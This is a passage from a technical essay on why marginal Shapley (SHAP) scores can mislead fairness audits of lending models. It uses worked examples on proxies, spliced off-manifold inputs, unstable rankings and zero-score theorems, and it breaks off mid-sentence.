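where *P*<sub>*S*</sub> is the distribution of the columns in *S*, *P*<sub>rest</sub> is the distribution of the others, and the product sign means drawing the two parts independently. With two columns, the sum has four terms. The empty and the full coalition contribute the real distribution, and the other two contribute the distribution in which *A* and *Z* are independent. In the 2% version, each mismatched pair therefore has a weight of ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.13, compared with 0.01 in the data. The distance between *f* = *A* and *f* = *Z* rises from 0.14 to 0.51.

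Developers normally test a model on held-out rows from the same population. An error on one mismatched pair counts for 1% of the result in such a test, but for 13% under the measure that keeps marginal scores stable. A model can therefore pass its accuracy tests easily while the outputs behind its marginal scores remain almost untested. The imbalance can grow with the number of columns, because the real distribution supplies only two terms in the sum, which has 1,048,576 terms when there are 20 columns.

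### What fills the gaps

The learning algorithm determines the outputs that the data leave open. A decision tree trained on the exact version can separate the applicants perfectly with one split on either column, so it splits only once. The score for sex is 1/2 or 0, depending on how the software breaks the tie. A random forest that picks a column at random for each split will use sex in about half its trees and the job code in the rest, so *u* and *w* are both close to 1/2 and each column scores about 1/4.

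A linear model trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks, can end with coefficients that depend on their random starting values. Let the model be *f* = *aA* + *zZ*, where *A* is sex and *Z* is the job code. Because the two columns are identical in the data, every training step changes *a* and *z* by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and sex scores 0.35 and the job code 0.15. Swapping the starting values swaps the scores, even though both models fit the data perfectly.

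When columns are continuous, the empty regions are corners of the space instead of single pairs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied how models behave there. They generated an outcome that depended only on one column, *x*₁, plus a little noise, and added an irrelevant column, *x*₂, that had a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁. They trained 100 random forests and 100 small neural networks on samples of 200 points.

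Near the data, the forests' predictions correctly varied with *x*₁ alone, but in the empty corners, where one column is high and the other low, they varied with both. Depending on its splits, a tree may group an empty corner with training examples from the end where both columns are high or from the end where both are low. Averaging over many trees blends the two, so changing *x*₂ changes the prediction there even though *x*₂ has no effect on the outcome. The neural networks failed differently, with outputs that varied much more from one network to the next in the empty corners than near the data.

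The forests' error is thus a bias that recurs every time, while the networks' error is mostly variance. An auditor who retrains a network several times has a good chance of noticing its unstable scores. Retraining a forest could instead give consistent scores that credit an irrelevant column.

The form of the model also affects its predictions beyond the range of the training data. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the network is piecewise linear. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that the outermost linear pieces continue beyond the data because there are no examples there to change their slope, and that this produces confident and badly wrong predictions. Ordinary regression trees instead predict a constant value there, as *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026)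 notes in proposing a tree whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. A spliced input usually lies within the normal range of each column, so it is more likely to fall in a gap in the data within those ranges than outside them.

More training data of the same kind may not help much. *TabularMath* (2026) tested models on tables generated from school mathematics problems. As the number of training rows increased from 32 to 2,048, the accuracy of TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, rose from 16% to 62% on randomly drawn test rows. On rows outside the training distribution, it rose from 3% to 10.5% and then fell to 8.2%. Exact arithmetic is a harder test than credit scoring, but the pattern fits the lending example, where a million more applicants with *A* = *Z* would provide no information about *u* or *w*.

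### Wrong explanations of accurate models

To find out how often off-manifold outputs distort an explanation, researchers need a case where they know the right answer. Frye and colleagues built one using outlier detection. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers because their first five features were readings of the opposite value from the other fifteen.

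In one experiment, an isolation forest, which flags points that random splits quickly separate from the rest, was trained on each of eight datasets with different levels of noise. All eight forests detected outliers with 100% accuracy. Marginal and conditional scores were then computed for the outliers, and an explanation was counted as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

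The splicing caused this, because combining a point whose hidden value is 0 with one whose hidden value is 1 produces an outlier, a row whose features are inconsistent with each other. The marginal calculation therefore created new outliers, and the detector's outputs were distributed very differently on spliced rows than on real ones. In one example, the seventh feature, which was normal, scored higher than three of the five abnormal ones.

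The experiment shows that marginal explanations can be wrong even when the model is perfectly accurate on the data, but the error rates probably do not carry over to lending. An outlier detector is built to react to unusual combinations, so splicing affects it more than most models. The test was also strict, since a single misplaced feature made an explanation wrong, and the conditional method was given the true distribution, which an auditor would have to estimate. The detector does react to the seventh feature when it receives a spliced row, and a defender of marginal scores could point this out. But the question was why the detector flagged a particular real point, and the seventh feature was not the reason.

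Other experiments suggest that the size of the problem varies greatly with the model and the data. Several use permutation importance, a related method that measures how much accuracy a model loses when one column is shuffled among the rows, which also creates spliced inputs. In a simulation with ten columns and 2,000 rows, Hooker and Mentch gave five columns equal effects on the outcome and made two of them strongly correlated. With random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a column whose true effect was 20% larger. With linear regression, the columns ranked correctly, but the true relationship was linear, which favored that model.

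*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reports one case in which shuffling a column freely made its importance about 300% higher than restricting the shuffling to plausible values. In another analysis, extrapolating to unrealistic inputs had little impact on either a neural network or a random forest. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a score is wrong because some inputs were unrealistic, and needs to check how the particular model behaves on them.

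Comparisons between real models are harder to interpret. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between trees and linear models. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports the same kind of disagreement about credit features, such as delinquencies and recent inquiries, among models with similarly low error.

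These results fit the account of *u* and *w*, but other causes could contribute. Thackshanaramana matched models on their yes-or-no predictions, and two models can agree on those while giving the same person quite different probabilities. Sampling error in SHAP can also change the top features, even when the model stays fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the effects of retraining and sampling error by varying the random seeds for training and explanation independently. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on small datasets, and sampling caused more on large ones.

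Thackshanaramana also argues that the SHAP values of two tree models must converge as the data grow, because their predictions converge. The stability theorems show that this does not hold for marginal scores in general, since two models' predictions can converge everywhere in the data while their outputs on spliced inputs still differ.

### Inputs that arrive after deployment

The best defense of marginal scores is that the lender will act on the model's outputs for off-manifold inputs if such inputs arrive later. For example, if a job that only men held opens to women, an auditor who looked only at past applicants would not see how the model will treat the first woman to hold it.

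There is good evidence for this concern. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models with equal performance on held-out data often behave very differently in real-world conditions. Training returns an arbitrary one of these models, and which one it returns can have large effects in a new setting. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, considers synthetic inputs appropriate for explaining a model, rather than the wider system in which people's features affect one another. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) holds that two models that differ only off the data manifold need different explanations for points off it but not for points on it.

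The reply justifies testing mismatched inputs, but it does not follow that a marginal score summarizes the results well. Many spliced inputs will never occur in practice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a column that is the product of two others. A lender's file might similarly contain a loan amount, an income and the ratio of loan to income. If the loan is $200,000 and the income is $50,000, the ratio is 4, but a spliced row can combine those amounts with another applicant's ratio of 1.5. As long as the lender's software calculates the ratio, no future applicant can submit that row, yet the model's output for it still enters the score.

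The marginal score uses the wrong frequencies even for inputs that could occur. If the share of mismatched applicants rose from 2% to 10%, the models *f* = *A* and *f* = *Z* would give different outputs for 10% of applicants, but the score would still be calculated as if sex and job code were unrelated.

Models with the same score can also differ in ways that matter to a future applicant. In the exact version, sex has a score of 1/4 in three of the models in the table. The next applicant with *A* = 1 and *Z* = 0 would get 1/2 from the average, 0 from the model that requires both columns to be 1, and 1 from the model that requires either. An auditor can find the output by running the model on that pair, which takes less work than computing the Shapley value. With more columns, the auditor would have to choose which new combinations are plausible and estimate how common they will be, but using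 the marginal method already involves these judgements, because it treats the known and missing columns as independent.

Finally, the reply depends on the audited model still being in use when the new applicants come. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that unstable marginal explanations can cause trouble when companies retrain their models periodically. In the exact version, a lender could retrain on the same file and the score for sex could fall from 1/2 to 0 without any change in how the model treats existing applicants. Once mismatched applicants arrive and repay or default, the next training data will include evidence about *u* and *w*, and retraining may replace the outputs that the audit measured.

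## How an audit clears a proxy or blames the wrong column

The open outputs *u* and *w* account for some, but not all, of the mistakes auditors make with marginal scores. Others would occur even if the auditor ran the model only on real applicants' records, so a version of the Shapley value that avoids spliced inputs would not prevent them.

### A column that the model never receives

A column that the model does not use always gets a marginal score of zero, so a lender that deletes the sex column before training gets a zero for sex, whatever the model decides. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, point out that every method that works by changing inputs has this property. An auditor who treated a zero as proof of fairness would judge any model without a race column to be fair by race. Researchers call this standard fairness through unawareness,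 and Mase and colleagues consider it unreliable because of proxies.

Mase and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Race is not one of its inputs, so the marginal Shapley score for race would be zero. They applied their own version of the Shapley value, which requires only the recorded ratings, to 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida. Race got a positive score for every Black defendant and a negative score for every White one. The ratings therefore carry information about race, although recorded reoffending also differed between the two groups.

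A similar question arose over the Apple Card in 2019. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino recall that women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input.

In the two-column example, an auditor can make this mistake, treating the lack of a sex field on the form as evidence about who gets the loans, even without off-manifold inputs. Suppose the lender deletes sex and the trained model is *f* = *Z*. Its only input is the job code, and both values of the job code are common. Yet in the exact version every applicant gets the same output as from *f* = *A*, and in the 2% version 98% of them do.

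Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders usually delete the columns they identify as proxies. According to earlier research that Sharma cites, practitioners find these columns by looking for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", and often keep green, yellow and red lists.

A correlation check can miss a column that identifies only a few people. Suppose a yes-or-no column is 1 for 2% of women and 0 for everyone else, and the model adds 0.5 to the predicted risk of anyone with a 1. If half the applicants are women, the column's correlation with sex is only 0.10. Its global marginal score is about 0.01, because 99% of applicants have a 0 and each of them gets a tiny score. An auditor would probably clear the column on both measures, although it adds 50 percentage points to the predicted risk of 1% of applicants, all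 of them women.

This mistake comes from averaging over everyone, both in the correlation and in the global score. Spliced inputs don't cause it either. Instead of averaging, Sharma proposes finding the value, or range of values, at which the share of group members is highest. In this example the share is 100% at the value 1, so the column fails the test.

The threshold for that share must depend on the group's size. If half the population belongs to a group, a share of 95% means the value is 19 times as common among members as among others. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the same share requires the value to be about 614 times as common. A fixed threshold would therefore let through much stronger proxies for small groups. Sharma fixes the ratio instead. With a ratio of 19, the threshold share for the 3% group is 37%.

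### Rebuilding the attribute from other columns

A model can also keep the sex column among its inputs, stop responding to it, and go on making the same decisions. Frye and colleagues give a general argument for this. Suppose the other columns determine a person's sex exactly, so that *x*₁ = *ψ*(*x*₂, …, *x*ₙ), where *x*₁ is the sex column. Any model *f* then has a counterpart that uses this expression in place of the column:

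$$\tilde f(x_2,\ldots,x_n)=f\bigl(\psi(x_2,\ldots,x_n),\,x_2,\ldots,x_n\bigr).$$

The two models give every person in the data the same output, but the second does not use the sex column, so its marginal score for sex is zero. Both models have the same conditional scores, because those scores depend only on the outputs for people in the data. In the exact version of the lending example, *ψ* is the job code, and the substitution turns *f* = *A* into *f* = *Z*.

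Nobody has to make this substitution by hand, because a well-meant fairness penalty can have much the same effect. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on the census records of about 49,000 Americans to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The network was 85% accurate. They then trained it for another 200 passes through the data with an extra term in the training objective:

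$$\text{penalty}=3\,\bigl|f(x\text{ with sex}=1)-f(x\text{ with sex}=0)\bigr|.$$

A developer who wanted the network to ignore sex could reasonably choose this penalty. The penalised network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for more than 98.5% of people. Its marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional score barely moved. (The global scores in this experiment measure each column's share of the network's accuracy, not its mean absolute effect.)

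In the exact version of the lending example, such a penalty can change a score without changing any applicant's output. Suppose the model starts as *f* = *A*. For an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1, the penalty compares the actual output of 1 with *w*, the output for the same job code and the other sex. For an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 0, it compares the actual output of 0 with *u*. The penalty is therefore zero when *u* = 0 and *w* = 1, which turns the model into *f* = *Z*. The score for sex, (1 + *u* − *w*)/4, then falls from 1/2 to 0.

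In this case, off-manifold evaluation causes the change in the score, because the penalty changed only the outputs for two inputs that never occur. A defender of marginal scores could rightly reply that the new score is correct, since the model has stopped responding to the sex field. But an auditor who concluded from the two scores that the lender had removed its dependence on sex would be wrong about every decision in the file.

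The census experiment is weaker evidence than the worked example. If the network's direct response to sex was small to begin with, removing it could leave 98.5% of the predictions unchanged even if no other column replaced it. The nearly unchanged conditional score doesn't rule this out. It implies that the predictions still carry about as much information about sex as before, but some of that information could come from columns that help predict income regardless of their correlation with sex. The experiment does show that a marginal score can drop to zero while very few decisions change.

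Developers can also mislead explanations on purpose.

A model may also reconstruct sex from columns that individually reveal nothing about it. Sharma, following Weerts and colleagues, distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that carry the information jointly. Suppose columns *B* and *C* are each 1 for half of the men and half of the women, and 0 for everyone else. They always match for women and always differ for men. Together the columns determine sex, although neither correlates with it.

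Suppose the model returns 1 when *B* and *C* differ and 0 when they agree. For an applicant with *B* = 1 and *C* = 0, the output is 1 and the average is 1/2. Fixing either column alone leaves the average at 1/2, so each column adds 0 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, which gives each an attribution of 1/4. An auditor would see that both columns are influential but that neither correlates with sex, and would clear both, even though the model's output depends only on sex. All four combinations of *B* and *C* are equally common, so the model never receives an unusual input. The audit fails because it checks the correlations one column at a time. Navya and colleagues avoided this in their audit of the Taiwanese credit records by predicting gender from all the remaining columns together.

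### Ten proxies at 0.05 each

Several columns that carry the same information can each look unimportant. Suppose the lender deletes the sex column, but the file contains *k* other columns that are exact copies of it, and the model returns their average. Each copy has a coefficient of 1/*k*, and every applicant's value is 1/2 away from the mean. By the formula for linear models, each copy's global marginal score is

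$$\frac1k\times\frac12=\frac1{2k}.$$

A single copy scores 0.5, two copies score 0.25 each and ten copies score 0.05 each.

The split can mislead an auditor who ranks columns by score. Suppose the model with ten copies also adds 0.2 for applicants whose income is above the median. Income then ranks first with a score of 0.1, twice that of any copy. But the ten copies together contribute 0.5, five times as much as income. An auditor who investigates only columns that score at least 0.1 would look into income and clear every proxy.

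The conditional version also gives each copy 1/(2*k*), so spliced inputs don't cause the splitting. One copy reveals the values of all the others, so whichever copy comes first in an ordering gets the whole 1/2 and the rest get nothing. Each copy comes first in 1/*k* of the orderings. The model's outputs on off-manifold inputs do affect whether the marginal split is even. A model that uses only the first copy gives every applicant the same output as the average of the copies does, but its marginal scores are 1/2 for that copy and 0 for the other nine. The total is 1/2 either way, which is the reason for scoring such columns as a group.

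Other measures of importance can do worse. *Feature Importance* (2023) compares Shapley values with LOCO (leave one covariate out), which measures how much accuracy a model loses when a column is missing. If a column is perfectly correlated with another, its LOCO value is zero. An auditor who tested ten exact copies this way would find that removing any one of them loses no accuracy, and might clear all ten. Even a slightly imperfect copy hides most of a column's effect. In the 2% version, suppose that the outcome is exactly *A*. Leaving out sex and predicting the outcome from the job code alone raises the mean squared error from zero to only 0.0196, compared with 0.25 for predicting the average for everyone.

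Credit can also split between a protected column and its proxies when the lender keeps both as inputs. If the model returns the average of *A* and *Z*, each scores 0.25, although in the exact version the output equals the applicant's sex. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, calls such splits technically correct but socially misleading about where the discrimination comes from.

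Real credit files contain many columns that are near-copies of each other. The Taiwanese file that Navya and colleagues audited has six columns for monthly bills, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.95 among them. Any influence of bill size on the model can therefore spread over six bars of the chart.

### Which of two columns ranks first

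Training can also favour one near-copy over another, and the favourite can change when the lender retrains. Caraker and colleagues proved, in a proof that they checked by computer, that this makes some audits nearly random. They consider an audit that compares two columns, a proxy for the protected attribute and a neutral column, and flags the proxy if it ranks higher. The result rests on four assumptions:

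- The two columns are correlated.
- They have similar importance on average over many training runs.
- Training involves some randomness, such as a random sample of rows for each tree.
- The training algorithm treats the columns alike, so that swapping them in the data would swap their roles in the model.

Under these assumptions, an audit of a single model flags the proxy with probability close to 1/2. Two auditors who each examine a separately trained model reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

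The two columns are equally likely to rank in either order only when they are equally important on average. Let Δ be the difference between their average scores and *σ* the standard deviation of that difference from one training run to the next. Caraker and colleagues show that the less common order then has a probability of about Φ(−Δ/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when Δ is zero, 31% when Δ is half of *σ*, 16% when Δ equals *σ* and 2% when Δ is twice *σ*. For a single model, the theorem's condition of similar importance allows Δ to be larger than *σ*, so it includes pairs whose order is fairly predictable.

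The ranking can reverse without off-manifold outputs, though they make the scores change more. In the 2% version, for an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1, changing the model from *f* = *A* to *f* = *Z* changes the marginal scores of sex and the job code from 1/2 and 0 to 0 and 1/2. The conditional scores change only from 0.26 and 0.24 to 0.24 and 0.26, but their ranking also reverses. Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional scores have the same problem when the two columns have equal effects on the outcome and symmetrical positions in the causal graph. The sizes of the conditional scores would at least show an auditor that the columns are nearly tied.

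To find out how common such reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of columns had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. In 52 of the 77 (68%), the less common order of at least one such pair appeared in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 40 of the 43 datasets with at least 20 columns. But a dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, so most of its pairs can still be stable. In the census income data, for example, 10 of 91 pairs were unstable.

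The most extreme reversals occurred in a dataset of breast tumour measurements. The columns for worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and the less common order of importance appeared in 48% of cases. Another pair in the same data, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order only 2% of the time. Some of the instability arose because each model had a different test set. When Caraker and colleagues used the same test set for every model, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

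The formula also tends to overstate how often reversals happen for the pairs closest to a tie. Among 674 correlated pairs for which Δ was less than half of *σ*, it predicts a reversal rate of about 40%, but the actual average was 18%. It is less clear how similar two columns must be for reversals to occur, because two of the paper's experiments disagree. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the columns' true coefficients, reversals occurred 48% of the time in one experiment and never in the other.

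The LendingClub results are the most relevant to fair lending. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs among the three pairs of correlated columns in the file, which contains 32,581 loans. One pair is age and the length of the applicant's credit history, which Sharma uses as an example of a possible proxy for age. Their correlation is 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so it consistently ranked higher. The pair an auditor would most want to compare therefore did not meet the condition of similar importance.

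Top-ranked columns are often stable in other studies as well. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit card default. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, while columns in the middle of the ranking changed position from model to model. But a result that is stable under one set of modelling choices may change under another. In the audit by Navya and colleagues, the latest repayment status ranked first in the models with only financial columns.

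*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found a similar pattern with 47 features. It measured the overlap between the top five columns of separately trained models, dividing the number of columns in both lists by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for a neural network. An auditor can therefore be more confident about the top of the list for a tree model than for a single neural network. This helps little with weak proxies, which are likely to rank lower.

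Rankings can shift for individual applicants too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, 43.2% had a different top reason for denial depending on the model. An American lender that took its reasons from one such model could send the same applicant a notice with a different reason after retraining. Computing the explanations also introduces some variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that, in repeated runs on one kind of neural network, a person's top-ranked column stayed first about 96% to 97% of the time in German credit data, but only 70.2% of the time in another public credit file, Give Me Some Credit.

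### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models with different random seeds, computing each column's mean absolute SHAP score in every model, and averaging the results. Two columns that training treats alike then get nearly equal averages, so the auditor reports a tie instead of an arbitrary order. In the German credit data, a person's type of job and whether they have their own telephone changed order 40% of the time with single models, but did not with averages over 25 models.

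The number of models required depends on how close the columns are. To keep reversals to 5%, an auditor needs about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If Δ is equal to *σ*, three models are enough, but the perimeter and area of tumours differ by only about 0.15 *σ*, which requires about 120. Caraker and colleagues report that reversals for this pair fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages over 25, and to zero with averages over 50. The zero is not informative, because they had trained only 50 models, and there is only one way to average all of them.

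Averaging has a more basic limit because a lender deploys only one model. In the exact version of the lending example, suppose training produces *f* = *A* half the time and *f* = *Z* the other half. The averaged score is 0.25 for each column, but neither model has those scores. The average is useful for learning what the lender's training procedure tends to produce, but anyone who wants to know how the deployed model treats the sex field still has to examine that model. Caraker and colleagues themselves advise reporting the single model's scores, with a warning about instability, when debugging a deployed model.

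An outside auditor may also be unable to retrain the model, since that requires the lender's data and training code. And retraining with new random seeds misses some instability. If XGBoost uses all the rows and columns for each tree, it produces the same model for every seed, so the rankings would look perfectly stable. But when Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained on different samples of 80% of the rows, the rankings changed again.

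Averaging scores across models does not remove an error that recurs in every model. If the lender has deleted the sex column, that column scores zero in all of them. If ten copies of a column share the credit, each still scores 0.05. Hooker and Mentch found that random forests can also consistently give credit to an irrelevant column, and averaging would preserve that credit.

### When the model and the score can both be wrong

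Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank of England's model review division but wrote in their own names, ran an experiment that seems to show that correlation makes attribution unreliable in general. They generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features each. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

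Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They ranked the features using SHAP and three other explanation methods, and compared these rankings with the ranking of the weights used to generate the data. They ran the experiment 500 times and measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With independent features, agreement was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and the model, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

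These errors are large for such mild correlations, but they could come from the fitted model or from the attribution method. The weights that generated the data describe how the outcome depends on each column, and the fitted model may use the columns differently. Suppose a random forest relies partly on a column that only correlates with a real cause. An attribution that correctly reflects this reliance would count as an error in the experiment, although an auditor of the forest needs to know about it. The attribution could also be wrong about the forest, because of spliced inputs or for some other reason, and comparing it with the true weights doesn't distinguish these cases.

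The linear regression offers a way to separate errors in attribution from errors in the model. Its marginal scores depend directly on its fitted coefficients, so comparing the SHAP ranking with those coefficients would isolate the first kind of error, and comparing the coefficients with the true weights would isolate the second. Without these comparisons, the experiment is good evidence against using SHAP on a fitted model to learn what causes defaults, but much weaker evidence that SHAP misreports which columns a lender's model uses.

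### A low score for race in census data

An auditor faces the opposite difficulty with a score and a group disparity but no known truth. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents a tool that trains a neural network on a dataset and checks it for bias. On the census income data, the network was 84.1% accurate, and race was one of its inputs. The SHAP score for race was 0.010 in log odds, compared with 0.891 for years of education, 0.690 for age and 0.688 for marital status. Yet one racial group received favourable predictions only 56.4% as often as the other (a parity ratio of 0.564). Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race influences the predictions through proxies.

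The result is a fair warning against clearing a model because race has a low score, since an auditor who did so here would miss a large disparity. It doesn't establish that proxies explain the disparity, though. The ratio reflects every difference between the groups that affects the predictions, including differences in education, which the network might use the same way for everyone. Country of origin, which the tool also treats as protected, was another input and may account for part of the gap.

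The measurement is also rough. The fairness results come from 500 people, and the tool split the five racial categories in the data into two groups by whether the encoded value was above zero. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge that this method does not suit such attributes. The tool also analyses its own network, so its results may not apply to a model someone else built from the same data.

There is also no sign that spliced inputs produced the low score. A network that barely responds to the race field would get a low score even if all its outputs were sensible. In the 2% version of the lending example, the model *f* = *Z* gives a favourable output to 98% of one sex and 2% of the other, a parity ratio of 0.02, while the score for sex is correctly zero. An auditor could test the proxy explanation in the census data by checking how well the network's other inputs predict race, and then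 whether the disparity remains among people with the same education and other legitimate qualifications.

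## What a score near zero proves

A low score for race did not rule out proxy discrimination in the census network. Under strict conditions, marginal scores can prove that a program does not use a column. They cannot prove that its decisions do not depend on the trait the column records, and conditional scores prove only part of this.

The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero to a column that adds nothing, but other columns can score zero too. Positive contributions to some coalitions can cancel negative contributions to others (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026, *Null importance*). *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature can be relevant to a particular prediction and have an exact Shapley value of zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed with a counterexample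 that this can happen for every applicant at once, so even a global score of zero does not prove that a column adds nothing.

### A ring of data with zero scores

Their data have two features and lie on a ring in the plane. The model's output varies with both features around the ring, yet the marginal score of the first feature is zero at every point on it. A point on the left of the ring and a point on the right can have the same second feature but different outputs. So nobody could reproduce the model's outputs from the second feature alone, even for the people in the data.

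Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the example by linear programming, which works because marginal scores are linear in the model's outputs. They divided the plane into cells and treated the output in each cell as an unknown. They required the first feature's score to be zero in every occupied cell, and maximised the difference in output between two cells that differ only in that feature. The outputs in the empty cells could take whatever values made the scores zero.

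One of their smaller examples has nine cells, four of them occupied. A lending case of that size is easy to check by hand. Suppose young and old applicants ask only for medium loans, and middle-aged applicants only for small or large ones. Each of these four real combinations accounts for a quarter of the applicants. The table gives the predicted risk of default, with the real combinations in bold.

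| Age | Small loan | Medium loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 | **2/3** | 0 |
| Middle-aged | **1/2** | 1/2 | **1/2** |
| Old | 1 | **1/3** | 1 |

Young and old applicants ask for the same loan, and the young ones get twice the predicted risk. The average output is 1/2. For a young applicant, holding age fixed gives a medium loan half the time and a small or large one otherwise, so *v*({age}) is 1/3. Holding the loan size fixed gives *v*({loan}) = 1/2. The score for age is

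$$\varphi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac13-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac23-\tfrac12\bigr)=-\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac1{12}=0.$$

Fixing age first lowers the predicted risk, because the model predicts no risk for young people with small or large loans, and no such people exist. Fixing age second raises the risk by the same amount, so the two changes cancel and the score for age is zero. Old applicants also score zero for age, with the signs reversed, and for middle-aged applicants both changes are zero. The young applicant's extra risk is attributed entirely to loan size, although an old applicant with the same loan has half the risk.

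Such exact cancellation is probably rare in trained models, since it requires the outputs in the empty cells to take particular values. Partial cancellation is more likely to happen by chance, and a developer who wanted to hide discrimination could arrange it.

### The extended distribution

The remedy is to look at scores beyond the real applicants. In the extended distribution, each column keeps its own values and their frequencies but is drawn independently of the others. The support of this distribution, called the extended support, contains every possible combination of the columns' values. It consists of all nine cells in the loan example and all four pairs of *A* and *Z* in the exact version of the two-column example, where each pair has a probability of 25%.

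Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a column's marginal score is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model ignores the column throughout that support. Real applicants lie inside the extended support, so the conclusion covers them too. In the 2% version, all four pairs occur in the data, so zero scores for all real applicants are enough to show that the model ignores the column.

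With two binary columns the proof takes a few lines. Let *D*<sub>*z*</sub> = *f*(1, *z*) − *f*(0, *z*) be the effect of changing the sex field when the job code is *z*, and let *D̄* be the average of *D*<sub>0</sub> and *D*<sub>1</sub>. Subtracting the score of sex at (0, *z*) from its score at (1, *z*) gives

$$\varphi_A(1,z)-\varphi_A(0,z)=\tfrac12\bar D+\tfrac12 D_z.$$

If all four scores are zero, *D*<sub>*z*</sub> = −*D̄* for both job codes. Averaging over the job codes gives *D̄* = −*D̄*, so *D̄* is zero and so is each *D*<sub>*z*</sub>. Changing the sex field therefore never changes the output. In the loan example, the effect of age went unnoticed because the cells where it was reversed were empty, and nobody computed scores there.

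In the general proof, the score is the difference between two averages, one over coalitions that include the column and one over coalitions that don't. The second average cannot depend on the column. If the score is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first cannot depend on it either. The first average includes the full coalition, where the value function is the model itself, with a weight of 1/*d* for *d* columns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this to show that the averaging is invertible, so only a model that ignores the column can have a score of zero everywhere.

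The result also lets an auditor drop several columns at once. If each column scores zero across the extended support, the model ignores all of them. A test confined to real applicants does not guarantee this. In the exact version, an auditor could drop either column from a model that averages *A* and *Z*, because the other supplies the same value, but could not drop both. Raskutti and colleagues use the same kind of model to show that a column can add no information beyond the others even though the program uses it.

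### Small scores and shuffled columns

Computed scores are seldom exactly zero, so auditors need a result for small ones. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the auditor both computes the scores and averages their absolute values over the extended distribution. If the average for a column is at most *ε*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function *g* that does not use the column satisfies

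$$\mathbb{E}^*\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]\le d^2\varepsilon,$$

where the star means that *X* comes from the extended distribution.

This bound is weak for a file with an ordinary number of columns. With 20 columns and an average score of 0.001, the right side is 0.4. But a function that returned 1/2 for everyone would have a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the bound provides no information until the average score falls below 1/1,600. The proof contains a more useful inequality, with the mean squared score in place of *ε*. It implies that the root mean square difference between *f* and *g* is at most *d* times the root mean square score. If every score is 0.001 in absolute value, that difference is at most 0.02. An auditor who wants to rely on the theorem should therefore average the squares as well as the absolute values.

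A third theorem applies directly to KernelSHAP. The bound becomes *d*²(*ε* + *η*), where *η* is the gap between the computed average and the value it would approach with unlimited data. This holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values poorly, which is useful because nobody has a general bound on that error. The theorem assumes the plain regression, so it does not cover zeros that come from the SHAP package's default of keeping ten features per prediction.

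To sample from the extended distribution, an auditor only has to scramble the data file:

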